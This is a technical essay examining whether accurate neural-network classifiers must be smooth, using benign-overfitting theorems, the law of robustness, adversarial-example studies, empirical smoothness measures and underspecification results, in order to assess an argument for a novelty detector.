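Park and colleagues proved a result for finite networks with one hidden layer of ordinary ReLU units. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the targets are numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error. A small share of the units start with ordinary random weights. Each of the others starts with weights that make it respond only on a tiny cap of the sphere, at a random place. During training, the ordinary units learn the underlying trend and the local units absorb whatever error remains at the training inputs. If n is the number of training inputs and a sets the size of the caps, the typical (root-mean-square) size of the spikes over the sphere is at most

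√(n · aᵈ⁻¹).

With 10,000 training inputs on a sphere in three dimensions and a = 0.0001, this is 0.01. As the number of training inputs grows, both the training error and the excess over the lowest possible error go to zero.

This result also covers classification, because the targets may all be +1 or −1. The sign of the network's output is then a classifier whose excess error rate is at most the square root of the excess squared error. The theorem shows that an accurate trained network can be spiky, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces one, because people do not normally initialise networks this way.

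The steep slopes are unavoidable in this setting. Park and colleagues show that if overfitting is benign, the learned function differs from the true one by the full size of the noise at the training inputs, even though the average difference over all inputs vanishes. If the slope of this difference is at most L, an error of size e at a training input is still at least e/2 anywhere within a distance of e/(2L). In d dimensions, these neighbourhoods around the n training inputs have a total volume of order n/Lᵈ, which can become negligible only if L grows faster than n^(1/d). So in a fixed number of dimensions, models that fit noisy labels perfectly can be accurate only if they are rough.

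### The Sobolev-space theorem

Karhadkar and colleagues prove the companion result, that the smoothest functions that fit noisy labels predict badly. They measure roughness with a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function g and its derivatives up to order k:

‖g‖ = sum over all derivatives Dg up to order k of (∫ |Dg|ᵖ)^(1/p).

They consider every function that fits all the training labels and whose norm is at most γ times the smallest norm that allows this. For k between d/p and 1.5d/p, and with enough data, the excess error of all these functions is, with high probability, at least

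C · γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C does not depend on the amount of data. More data therefore never brings them close to the best possible predictor. In three dimensions, with k = 2 and p = 2, the exponent is −6. Allowing twice the minimum norm makes the guaranteed error 64 times smaller, but it remains above zero.

This exponent comes from how a spike's norm and volume depend on its radius. For small r, a spike of radius r has a norm of order r^((d − kp)/p), which is 1/√r in the three-dimensional case, so narrower spikes are rougher. Halving the radius of every spike raises the norm by a factor of √2 and reduces the volume that the spikes occupy by a factor of 8, which is (√2)⁶. For the error to vanish, the spikes have to become ever narrower relative to the gaps between training inputs, and their norm then exceeds any fixed multiple of the minimum. The benign rules of Belkin, Haas and Park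 and their colleagues have such spikes, so the theorem is compatible with their results.

It also applies only in a fixed dimension. A linear function w·x has the same slope everywhere, equal to the length of w, so the smoothest linear fit is the one with the shortest w. That fit can be very good when there are many more dimensions than examples. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026), this happens when a few input coordinates carry the signal and a great many low-variance coordinates absorb the noise. The paper also shows that minimising the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of w can make the excess error grow with the logarithm of the number of examples.

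### The law of robustness

The law of robustness may seem to support step 1, since it connects smoothness with the large size of modern networks. Suppose a model has p parameters and fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, and let the mean squared training error lie ε below σ², so that the model has fitted part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least

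(ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. With 60,000 parameters, about the minimum for fitting that many labels, the square root is 28. It falls to 1 only at 47 million parameters. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting them, where d is the number of pixels.

The formula comes from a counting argument. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, and consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with gentle slopes takes values close to its average on almost all inputs, so it cannot be near +1 on a sizeable share of them and near −1 on another. One of these two regions has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²), so the function fits all n labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with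 p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives a lower bound of about √(nd/p).

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The inputs have the concentration property used in the proof, which is called isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that have it. Gaussian distributions and even distributions over a sphere qualify. For photographs, Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an "effective dimension" well below the number of pixels.
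- The parameters have bounded size, and small changes in them make only small changes in the function.
- The labels contain noise. Without it, the model class might include a smooth function that is right everywhere, and no lower limit on L would follow.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other distributions. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for arbitrary distributions over a bounded region as of order n^(1/d). This requirement is weak in high dimensions. For MNIST's 784 pixels the bound is about 1.01, although it would be 3 with an effective dimension of 10.

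However, the law is about fitting training labels smoothly, and a smooth fit may be useless for prediction. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function that fits all the labels. At each training input it has a bump whose height equals the label and which falls to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training inputs. A new random point is also almost always more than 1 away from every training input, so the function is zero there and can't predict the label, even though it fits the training data perfectly and has a small Lipschitz constant.

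von Berg and colleagues prove a version for classifiers, with the average distance to the decision boundary in place of the Lipschitz constant. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error in its class, that distance can be at most of order √(p/(nd)) when d is large. With about as many parameters as examples, the boundary must therefore pass close to typical inputs. This too is a condition for fitting noise stably, not for being accurate.

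The law does not apply to a model that never fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could achieve this. Țifrea and colleagues attribute smoothness to early stopping in their appendix, and the theory supports that explanation better than it supports their main text. Stopping early removes one cause of roughness, but the network may still be rough for other reasons.

### Adversarial examples and separated classes

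Many image classifiers that are accurate on test photographs change their label when a photograph is altered in small, deliberately chosen ways. The altered images are called adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, experimenters typically allow each of an image's 3,072 numbers to change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. If "smooth" means that no change within this limit alters the label, accurate classifiers are often not smooth.

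These examples are weaker evidence of steep slopes. A change of 0.031 in every number moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. By the radius formula, a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of only 10/(√2 × 1.7), or about 4, could lose a margin of 10 over that distance. The change is hard for a person to see, but it is large compared with the width of the spikes above.

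Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can be both accurate and robust to such changes. Some researchers had concluded that the two goals conflict, because methods that make networks robust usually lower their accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images of different classes, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. An accurate classifier can keep its label fixed around every image as long as the alterations are smaller than half the smallest such distance.

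| Dataset | Usual size of alteration | Smallest gap between training images of different classes | Half the gap divided by the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. The gaps between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger.

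Yang and colleagues then prove that a smooth and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever all classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible member of class i) / r,

and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest value. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by no more than that, so each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At a cat, the value for "cat" is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A step shorter than r leaves the value for "cat" below 1 and all the others above 1, so the label stays the same.

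The proof shows that a classifier can be both accurate and smooth on such data, contrary to the claim that the two must conflict. It doesn't show that accuracy requires smoothness, since we could add spikes to this classifier as to any other. The construction requires knowing every possible member of each class. With only a training set, a natural substitute is to copy the label of the nearest training image, but that label may be a poor guide because pixel distance reflects meaning so badly. Wide gaps between classes are not very surprising under this distance, because one very different pixel is enough to put two images far apart, even if both show cats.

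### Where accuracy requires roughness

On some tasks, a smooth classifier cannot be accurate. One example is a unit square divided into 1,000 × 1,000 cells coloured like a chessboard, where the correct label is the colour of the cell. Moving an input 0.001 to the right always changes the correct label. A classifier that scores +1 at the centre of every white cell and −1 at the centre of every black cell must have a slope of at least 2/0.001 = 2,000 somewhere. A constant function, the smoothest possible classifier, is right half the time.

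The theorem on separated classes is of little help here. If we leave gaps of 0.0001 between the cells, r is 0.00005, and the "smooth" classifier that the theorem provides has a Lipschitz constant of up to 20,000. Accuracy can require a rapidly varying function whenever the correct answer varies rapidly. For example, if the task were to classify images by whether the first pixel's value is even or odd, the rule from the fox example would be correct.

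These examples suggest a weaker version of step 1 that is true. Let x and x′ be neighbouring inputs, each with the same distribution as the training inputs, and let y and y′ be their correct labels. If a classifier h has an error rate of ε, then

Pr[y ≠ y′] − 2ε ≤ Pr[h(x) ≠ h(x′)] ≤ Pr[y ≠ y′] + 2ε.

Both inequalities hold because the probability that h is wrong about at least one of the two inputs is at most 2ε, and when h is right about both, its labels differ exactly when the correct ones do. On the chessboard, a classifier with 99% accuracy must change its label on at least about 98% of moves to the right. For photographs, if the correct labels differ in 1% of neighbouring pairs, a classifier with 95% accuracy gives different labels in at most 11% of all neighbouring pairs.

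An accurate classifier's labels therefore differ between neighbouring familiar inputs about as often as the correct labels do. This holds even for spiky classifiers, since few pairs include an input inside a spike. The result concerns labels averaged over pairs, so it doesn't limit how steeply the scores can change, and whether it amounts to smoothness depends on the task.

The inequality also requires both members of the pair to come from the training distribution. If that distribution contains only cats and dogs, foxes have probability zero, and a classifier could label them in any pattern without affecting its accuracy. If accurate classifiers do treat foxes consistently, the reason must be how training selects among the many functions that are equally accurate on cats and dogs.

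## Smoothness and test accuracy in trained networks

An accurate classifier can have spikes, but ordinary training may rarely produce such a classifier. Several groups have trained large numbers of networks and checked whether the smoother ones are more accurate. The results depend a lot on how they measure smoothness and which networks they compare.

### Slopes near the data

Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on four collections of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks had up to 65 layers and up to a billion parameters, and varied in activation function and training settings. The main comparison covers only networks that classified every training image correctly, or at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100. That left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100. When a network makes no training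 errors, its generalisation gap equals its test error, so comparing gaps is in effect comparing test accuracy.

On all four datasets, networks with a lower average Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a smaller generalization gap. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and Novak and colleagues also counted how many linear pieces an image passes through as it shifts sideways. This count mostly reflected the number of units in the network and didn't generally correlate with the gap.

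They also trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in only one setting. The gap was smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with shifted copies of the training images than without, with ReLU units than with units whose output levels off, and with small training batches than with the whole dataset at every step. The Jacobian norm was also lower in all four cases.

Training on random labels is the most extreme case. Both networks in such a pair fit their training labels perfectly, but the one trained on random labels is right only by chance, on about 10% of test images. It has to give different labels to photographs that look alike, so it makes sense that its outputs change faster.

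The Jacobian norm is less reliable for single images. Test images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones. This happens because the norm is calculated from the network's output probabilities, which barely change where the network is confident. If a network gives a cat photo a 60% probability of being a dog, the two-class rate of change p(1 − p) is 0.24. If it gives 99.9%, the rate is 0.001, so the more confident mistake looks 240 times smoother.

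Novak and colleagues then measured the smoothness of an accurate MNIST network along ellipses through the input space. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near training images, but not along ellipses through random points. The network was also smoother along ellipses through three examples of one digit than along ellipses through three different digits. The density of linear pieces followed the same pattern. High confidence near the training data can't fully explain these results, because multiplying the logits by a constant changes the confidence without moving the pieces.

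This network was smoothest where it had training data, which is a problem for step 2 of the argument. The problem may not be severe, because a random point in the input space looks like static, unlike a photograph of a new animal. Novak and colleagues also warn against extending their findings to tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may change the correct answer.

### Network width and noisy labels

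Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) studied the effect of network width in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. When some training labels are wrong, test error often follows a curve called double descent. As networks get wider, the error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the width at which a network first fits every training label), and then falls again.

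The experiments used convolutional networks and ResNet18s trained on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. The first stage of each network had between 1 and 64 feature maps, and the last stage had eight times as many. The networks were trained without batch normalisation or weight decay, which might have smoothed them for other reasons. The "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root-mean-square operator norm of the Jacobian at the training images, so it is an average, although the name suggests a maximum.

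This constant rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, much as the test error did. Gamba and colleagues saw the same pattern in vision transformers. The product of the layer norms also peaked near the threshold in the convolutional networks and ResNets. Khromov and Singh independently found double descent in the steepest slope at any training input, so the pattern isn't limited to averages.

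All the networks beyond the threshold fit the same wrong labels, and the wider ones fit them with gentler slopes. This is consistent with the law of robustness, whose lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls as the number of parameters grows. The law implies only that smoother fits may exist, but these experiments suggest that training produces them.

Gamba and colleagues connect this to how sensitive a network is to its own weights. Suppose the first layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W, and let g be the gradient of one output f with respect to the result. The gradient of f with respect to W then has length ‖g‖ · ‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀg, which is at most ‖W‖₂ · ‖g‖ long, so

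‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖₂ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

If small changes to the weights hardly affect the output, then small changes to the input hardly affect it either, unless W is very large. The measured curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights also peaked near the same width as the slopes. Wide networks may therefore be smoother because training leaves them in flatter regions of the loss.

Among the narrowest networks, the correlation between smoothness and accuracy is reversed, and rougher networks are more accurate. As width increases in this range, test error falls while the slopes rise. This would be expected if the networks are too small for the task, because a network that barely responds to its input is smooth but inaccurate.

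### Within classes and between them

Gradient descent seems to prefer slowly varying functions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a wave to the training labels. For an image x, they moved a share

S(x) = α · (1 + sin(2πf · (‖x‖ − average length)))

of the label's weight from the correct class to all ten classes equally. If S is 0.5, the correct class keeps 0.55 and each of the others gets 0.05. A low frequency f makes S vary slowly with the length of the image vector, and a high f makes it vary fast. The networks picked up slow waves almost immediately and faster ones later, and they never learned the fastest in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily.

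More accurate networks can be smoother in some regions and less smooth in others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared six CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher test accuracy had lower frequencies on lines between images of the same class but higher frequencies on lines between images of different classes. They saw the same change when they trained on more images, used better data augmentation, or trained a second network on the first one's predictions. With Mixup, an augmentation method that blends pairs of training images, mild blending tended to increase the difference in frequency between the two kinds of line, while strong blending reduced both the difference and the accuracy.

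The pattern was less regular on ImageNet. Frequencies between classes rose during training, but frequencies within classes fell in ResNets and rose in CoAtNets. ImageNet's classes are more varied, and a ResNet50 had higher frequencies within the more varied classes.

On CIFAR-10, accurate classifiers are smooth within classes but not between them. This matters for novelty detection because an image from a new class, such as a fox, may well fall between the cat and dog images.

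In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues compared several smoothness measures on one large set of networks. They wanted to explain why a few networks do better on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy predicts. Their ImageNet collection had 28 standard networks, 5 from a robustness leaderboard, and 33 variants of CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger dataset. For each measure they report R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line accounts for.

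For the 33 networks other than CLIP, one of the test sets was ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of images from the same classes:

| Measure on the original test images | R² with accuracy on ImageNetV2 | More accurate networks have |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test accuracy | 1.00 | Higher values |
| High frequencies within classes | 0.92 | Lower values |
| High frequencies between classes | 0.73 | Higher values |
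| Jacobian norm | 0.00 | No clear difference |

Accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly predicts ordinary accuracy in these networks. The Jacobian norm must therefore also be nearly unrelated to ordinary accuracy, in strong contrast to Novak and colleagues' result. Differences in architecture and training recipe among the ImageNet networks may change the scale of the outputs in ways largely unrelated to accuracy. The frequency measure was much more closely related to accuracy on the same networks, so I trust it more as evidence that accurate networks are smooth within classes.

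None of the measures predicted well in every case. For the CLIP variants on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, ordinary accuracy had an R² of only 0.31. The best predictor, with an R² of 0.93, was how jaggedly the predictions change when one gradually replaces an image's Fourier phases with another image's. These phases encode the image's edges and shapes. The Jacobian norm reached 0.73, but we can't tell from R² alone whether the smoother variants did better.

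Networks that are smoother on familiar images can be less accurate under shift. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks from which they had removed 50% to 95% of the weights. Among networks made by finding an accurate subnetwork within random initial weights, instead of training the weights, those that were smoother within classes tended to be less accurate on images with Gaussian noise (R² 0.38), as did those with higher accuracy on ordinary images (R² 0.47).

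### Labels on altered copies

Ng and colleagues measured neighbourhood invariance in 3,222 networks, on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. Only 268 classified images, and the rest predicted either the star ratings of Amazon reviews or whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). The test domains had the same classes as the training data but came from a different source, such as another product category.

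They report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.79 means that the more invariant network is also the more accurate one in about 90% of pairs. As a baseline they used a method that estimates accuracy from a network's confidence, with a threshold set on familiar data. The table shows the best kind of alteration and the better of two baseline versions for each entry, apart from rounding:

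| Task and networks | Invariance, familiar data | Baseline, familiar data | Invariance, shifted data | Baseline, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Reviews, convolutional networks | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Inference, convolutional networks | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Inference, RoBERTa (a pretrained language model) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

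They also predicted the accuracy of individual networks on shifted data, using a line fitted to networks trained on other domains. The average error for images was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the baseline. For RoBERTa on reviews, it was 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 for the baseline.

The correlation depends heavily on how the images are altered. The image results in the table use random changes of geometry and lighting. τ on familiar images fell to 0.30 with erased patches and to 0.26 with flips and crops. Measures based on the norms of the weights, which also determine the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, had correlations close to zero or negative.

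The method also did worse in two other tests. When Ng and colleagues ranked review classifiers of different architectures together, the best τ was 0.59, below the baseline's 0.67. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, convolutional networks had a τ between 0.08 and 0.25, depending on how Ng and colleagues altered the text, though RoBERTa models still reached 0.54.

Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. If the alterations don't change the correct label, a network can be right on at most the copies that share its most common label. For example, a network that labels seven out of ten copies "cat" is wrong on at least three of them. Average invariance is therefore an upper limit on accuracy over the altered copies. Very low invariance guarantees low accuracy, but high invariance doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because the shared label can be wrong. In the experiments, this happens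 rarely enough, or evenly enough across networks, that invariance still ranks networks well by accuracy.

### Training time, label noise and augmentation

These correlations don't show that smoothness makes networks accurate, because several features of training affect both.

Training time can reverse the relationship between smoothness and accuracy. A network with random initial weights is very smooth, but it is right only by chance. Khromov and Singh found that the steepest slope grew 63-fold during training in a small network and 40-fold in one with 65,536 hidden units. A network can therefore become both steeper and more accurate as it trains, so comparing networks at different stages of training might suggest that roughness is good for accuracy.

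Novak and colleagues avoid this by including only networks that fit their training data, and Ng and colleagues by stopping each network at a set training loss, usually around 99% training accuracy. But Țifrea and colleagues stop training their detectors before they fit every label. Slopes grow during training, so these detectors are plausibly smoother than fully trained networks, although most of the evidence linking smoothness to accuracy comes from networks that were trained for longer.

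Fitting wrong labels makes a network both rougher and less accurate, so varying the label noise across networks tends to strengthen the correlation between smoothness and accuracy. Ng and colleagues added noise to some training sets because most of their experiments otherwise produced too narrow a range of accuracies. They varied the noise in all the RoBERTa experiments, where the best R² on shifted data was 0.97 for reviews and 0.94 for inference. The noise probably raised these figures, but it can't account for all of the correlation. The convolutional networks for inference also had varying noise and reached only 0.58, while the image classifiers had none and reached 0.89.

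Data augmentation teaches a network to give altered copies of an input the same label as the original, which makes the network smoother under those alterations. It also provides more varied training examples, which could improve accuracy even if smoothness had no effect. These two possible causes of higher accuracy are hard to separate in Novak and colleagues' paired experiment.

A common cause of smoothness and accuracy might be enough for the detector, because the argument for it requires only that accurate networks be smooth in practice. However, the correlation may disappear in networks trained differently, as the Jacobian result on ImageNet suggests.

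### Imposing smoothness

If smoothness itself improved accuracy, training a network to be smoother should make it more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2026 with small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They penalized a network whenever noise added to a training image moved the network's internal features by more than 0.032 times the size of the noise. The networks trained with and without the penalty had the same architecture and made 50 passes through the data.

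The table gives accuracy on unaltered held-out images, without and then with the penalty, for three kinds of final classifier:

| Final classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 98.24% → 98.36% | 78.97% → 76.31% | 73.20% → 65.19% |
| Support vector machine | 98.34% → 98.46% | 78.79% → 76.82% | 78.14% → 68.35% |
| Nearest prototype | 97.82% → 98.09% | 79.18% → 76.49% | 76.40% → 67.19% |

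Test accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on MNIST, little more than the variation between repeated runs. It fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.0 to 9.8 points on Imagenette. A heavier penalty made the networks break the limit less often but reduced accuracy further on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

These losses don't show that smooth classifiers are inherently less accurate. The limit applies to the features but not to the final linear layer, so dividing all the features by 100 and multiplying that layer's weights by 100 makes the features move 100 times less without changing any labels. The limit therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of labels, and the loss of accuracy must come from how the penalty affects training. Khan and colleagues attribute the large loss on Imagenette to slower convergence. The networks also broke the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and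 95% on CIFAR-10.

Networks can reach much higher accuracy under a strict limit. Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, well above all the CIFAR-10 figures in the table, including those without a penalty. They used a different network and training loss, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the limit lowers accuracy, but it does suggest that the effect depends heavily on the method.

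Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to cause mistakes. Khan and colleagues call it the most effective defence in experiments, but say it reduces accuracy on unaltered images. They cite accuracies of 84.92% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 56.61% under attack for TRADES, a 2019 method that balances the two.

Augmentation also imposes a kind of smoothness, and it usually raises accuracy. This is probably because it teaches the network to ignore changes that are common in real photographs and do not affect the correct label, such as shifts and changes in lighting. A penalty on sensitivity to random noise instead restricts the network in every direction of pixel space, including directions that help distinguish the classes. Step 1 of the argument is therefore more plausible for smoothness under realistic changes than for smoothness in pixel distance.

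### Typical inputs and worst cases

Most of these measures are averages over test images, lines or altered copies. They show that accurate networks usually produce similar outputs for ordinary variations of a familiar image, at least within a class. These averages would not reveal the narrow spikes in the theoretical examples.

Networks that classify unaltered test images accurately can still fail under deliberate attack. Khan and colleagues' ordinary MNIST networks classify about 98% of digits correctly, but almost none when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks with the smoothness penalty and a nearest-prototype classifier still classify about 53% correctly under the same attack.

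On CIFAR-10, the ordinary prototype network is 79% accurate, and the attacker had to move an image an average Euclidean distance of only 0.194 to change the label. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, that changes each number by less than one brightness level out of 255. The attacker needed the same average distance against the penalised version, although the penalty helped against attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

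A novelty detector may not need protection from the worst case, because novel inputs, such as images of foxes or new diseases, aren't designed to fool it. Good average behaviour could be enough if the average covered novel inputs. The averages here cover only familiar images or, in the work on shifted data, new images of familiar classes. These images still have a correct label that training has taught the network to give.

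## What smoothness implies for inputs unlike the training data

If a classifier has a small Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, its scores can't change quickly anywhere. What this implies about an unfamiliar input depends on how far away the nearest input with a known score is. So even this strong form of smoothness isn't enough on its own to support step 2 of the argument, which is that the classifier will treat seen and unseen novel inputs alike.

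### How far a known label extends

Let g(x) be the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", so the label is "cat" where g is positive and "dog" where it is negative. If g has a Lipschitz constant of L and x lies at a distance d from a training input x₀, then

g(x₀) − L·d ≤ g(x) ≤ g(x₀) + L·d.

Suppose g is 4 at a training photograph of a cat and L is 2. (Here L is the constant for the gap itself, so the √2 in the earlier radius formula drops out.) Within a distance of 2, g cannot fall below 0, so the label stays "cat". At a distance of 10, g may lie anywhere from −16 to 24. The classifier could then output "dog" with high confidence, or "cat" with more confidence than at the training photograph.

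Other training photographs narrow the range, because g has to satisfy the inequality for each of them. If the new input is also 10 away from a dog where g is −4, the range shrinks to −16 to 16. It cannot shrink further without more data. The function

g_low(x) = the largest of the values g(xᵢ) − L·‖x − xᵢ‖ over all training inputs xᵢ

has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, matches g at every training input and lies at the bottom of the range everywhere else. The smallest of the values g(xᵢ) + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ gives a matching function at the top. Wherever the range includes both signs, smoothness and the training data together leave the label open.

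The same limit applies to what a model learns about novel inputs. Țifrea and colleagues want each model in their ensemble to give the novel inputs in the unlabelled batch the label assigned to that model. If a model reaches a gap of 4 on a fox image in the batch and L is again 2, the guarantee covers new fox images within a distance of 2 of that image. Typical adversarial changes can move a CIFAR-10 image almost that far, by 1.7. Photographs of two different foxes usually differ by much more than 2. If the model still gives the second fox the assigned label, the cause must be something other than the Lipschitz bound.

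### Two smooth models that disagree

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in all the training data and range from −1 to 1. The correct label is "cat" if they are positive and "dog" if they are negative. Model A uses x₁ as its score and model B uses x₂. Both models have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and label every familiar input correctly. At (1, −1), model A's score is 1, so it outputs "cat", while model B's score is −1, so it outputs "dog".

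No two models with this constant and these training scores could differ more at (1, −1). The training input (1, 1) has a score of 1 and is a distance of 2 away, so the score at (1, −1) must be at least −1. The training input (−1, −1) has a score of −1 and is also a distance of 2 away, so the score at (1, −1) can be at most 1.

The average of x₁ and x₂ is a smoother solution, with a Lipschitz constant of about 0.71, and gives a tie at (1, −1), but training doesn't necessarily find it. For example, suppose a model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent. Each training example changes the weights in proportion to x₁ and x₂, which are equal, so both weights change by the same amount. The difference w₁ − w₂, which is the model's score at (1, −1), therefore keeps its initial value. Two runs from independent random weights give opposite labels there half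 the time, no matter how long they train.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls w₁ − w₂ towards zero. But it never changes the sign, so the two runs approach the same score and still output different labels.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so they determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day. Both epidemics follow smooth curves, but the first peaks with about 30% of the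 population infected at once and the second with about 5%.

They found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger dataset, all from the same pretrained weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets:

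| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Among the ResNets, accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as much on images with altered brightness. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pretraining made the networks much more accurate on every test, yet accuracy on images with altered contrast varied more among the BiT copies than among the ResNets. All these images show classes from the training data. For a new class, the training labels contain even less information about what the network should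 output.

Training data also does not fully determine how pretrained models for other kinds of data extrapolate. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses training data from the sine function and from a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by at most 0.007 on the training range, from −π to π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. The paper also finds that networks with indistinguishable training losses extrapolate differently when their inputs are in different formats. It reports that input format similarly governs how two pretrained models extrapolate: TimesFM, which forecasts time series, and TabPFN, which classifies table rows using labelled examples supplied with the query.

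In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly familiar labels constrain unfamiliar ones in TabPFN and a similar model. They adjusted the last part of the model to keep the correct labels on familiar rows while changing its own labels on a new batch. On nine of ten datasets, these two goals conflicted less when the batch came from a shifted distribution. Underspecification would predict this, because labels on shifted data can change with less disruption to familiar ones. They also have a theorem for extreme shifts, but its condition held on none of the ten datasets, so the support is empirical.

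### ReLU networks far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that confidence can approach 100% as inputs move away from the data. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, and each covers a convex region of the input space. If we multiply an input x by an ever larger factor α, it moves in a straight line and cannot return to a convex region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate eventually has the largest logit. Suppose the "cat" logit eventually exceeds the "dog" logit by 0.2α in a classifier with only these two classes. The probability of "cat" is then 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

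The theorem has three conditions:

- The network uses ReLU units or similar piecewise linear ones.
- Inputs can be arbitrarily large.
- No two classes have identical slopes in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

The result covers almost every direction, excluding only those in which two classes tie for the highest rate. It may extend beyond ReLU, since *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports a network with smooth GELU units that also diverged on both sides of its training data.

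A small Lipschitz constant keeps this overconfidence farther from the decision boundary but does not prevent it. With two classes, a probability of 99.9% requires a gap of 6.9 between their scores. If the gap's Lipschitz constant is 2, the network can reach that confidence only at distances of about 3.5 or more from the boundary. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from the data, all the bumps fade to zero, so every class gets about the same probability. A smooth classifier can therefore have either high or low confidence far from the data.

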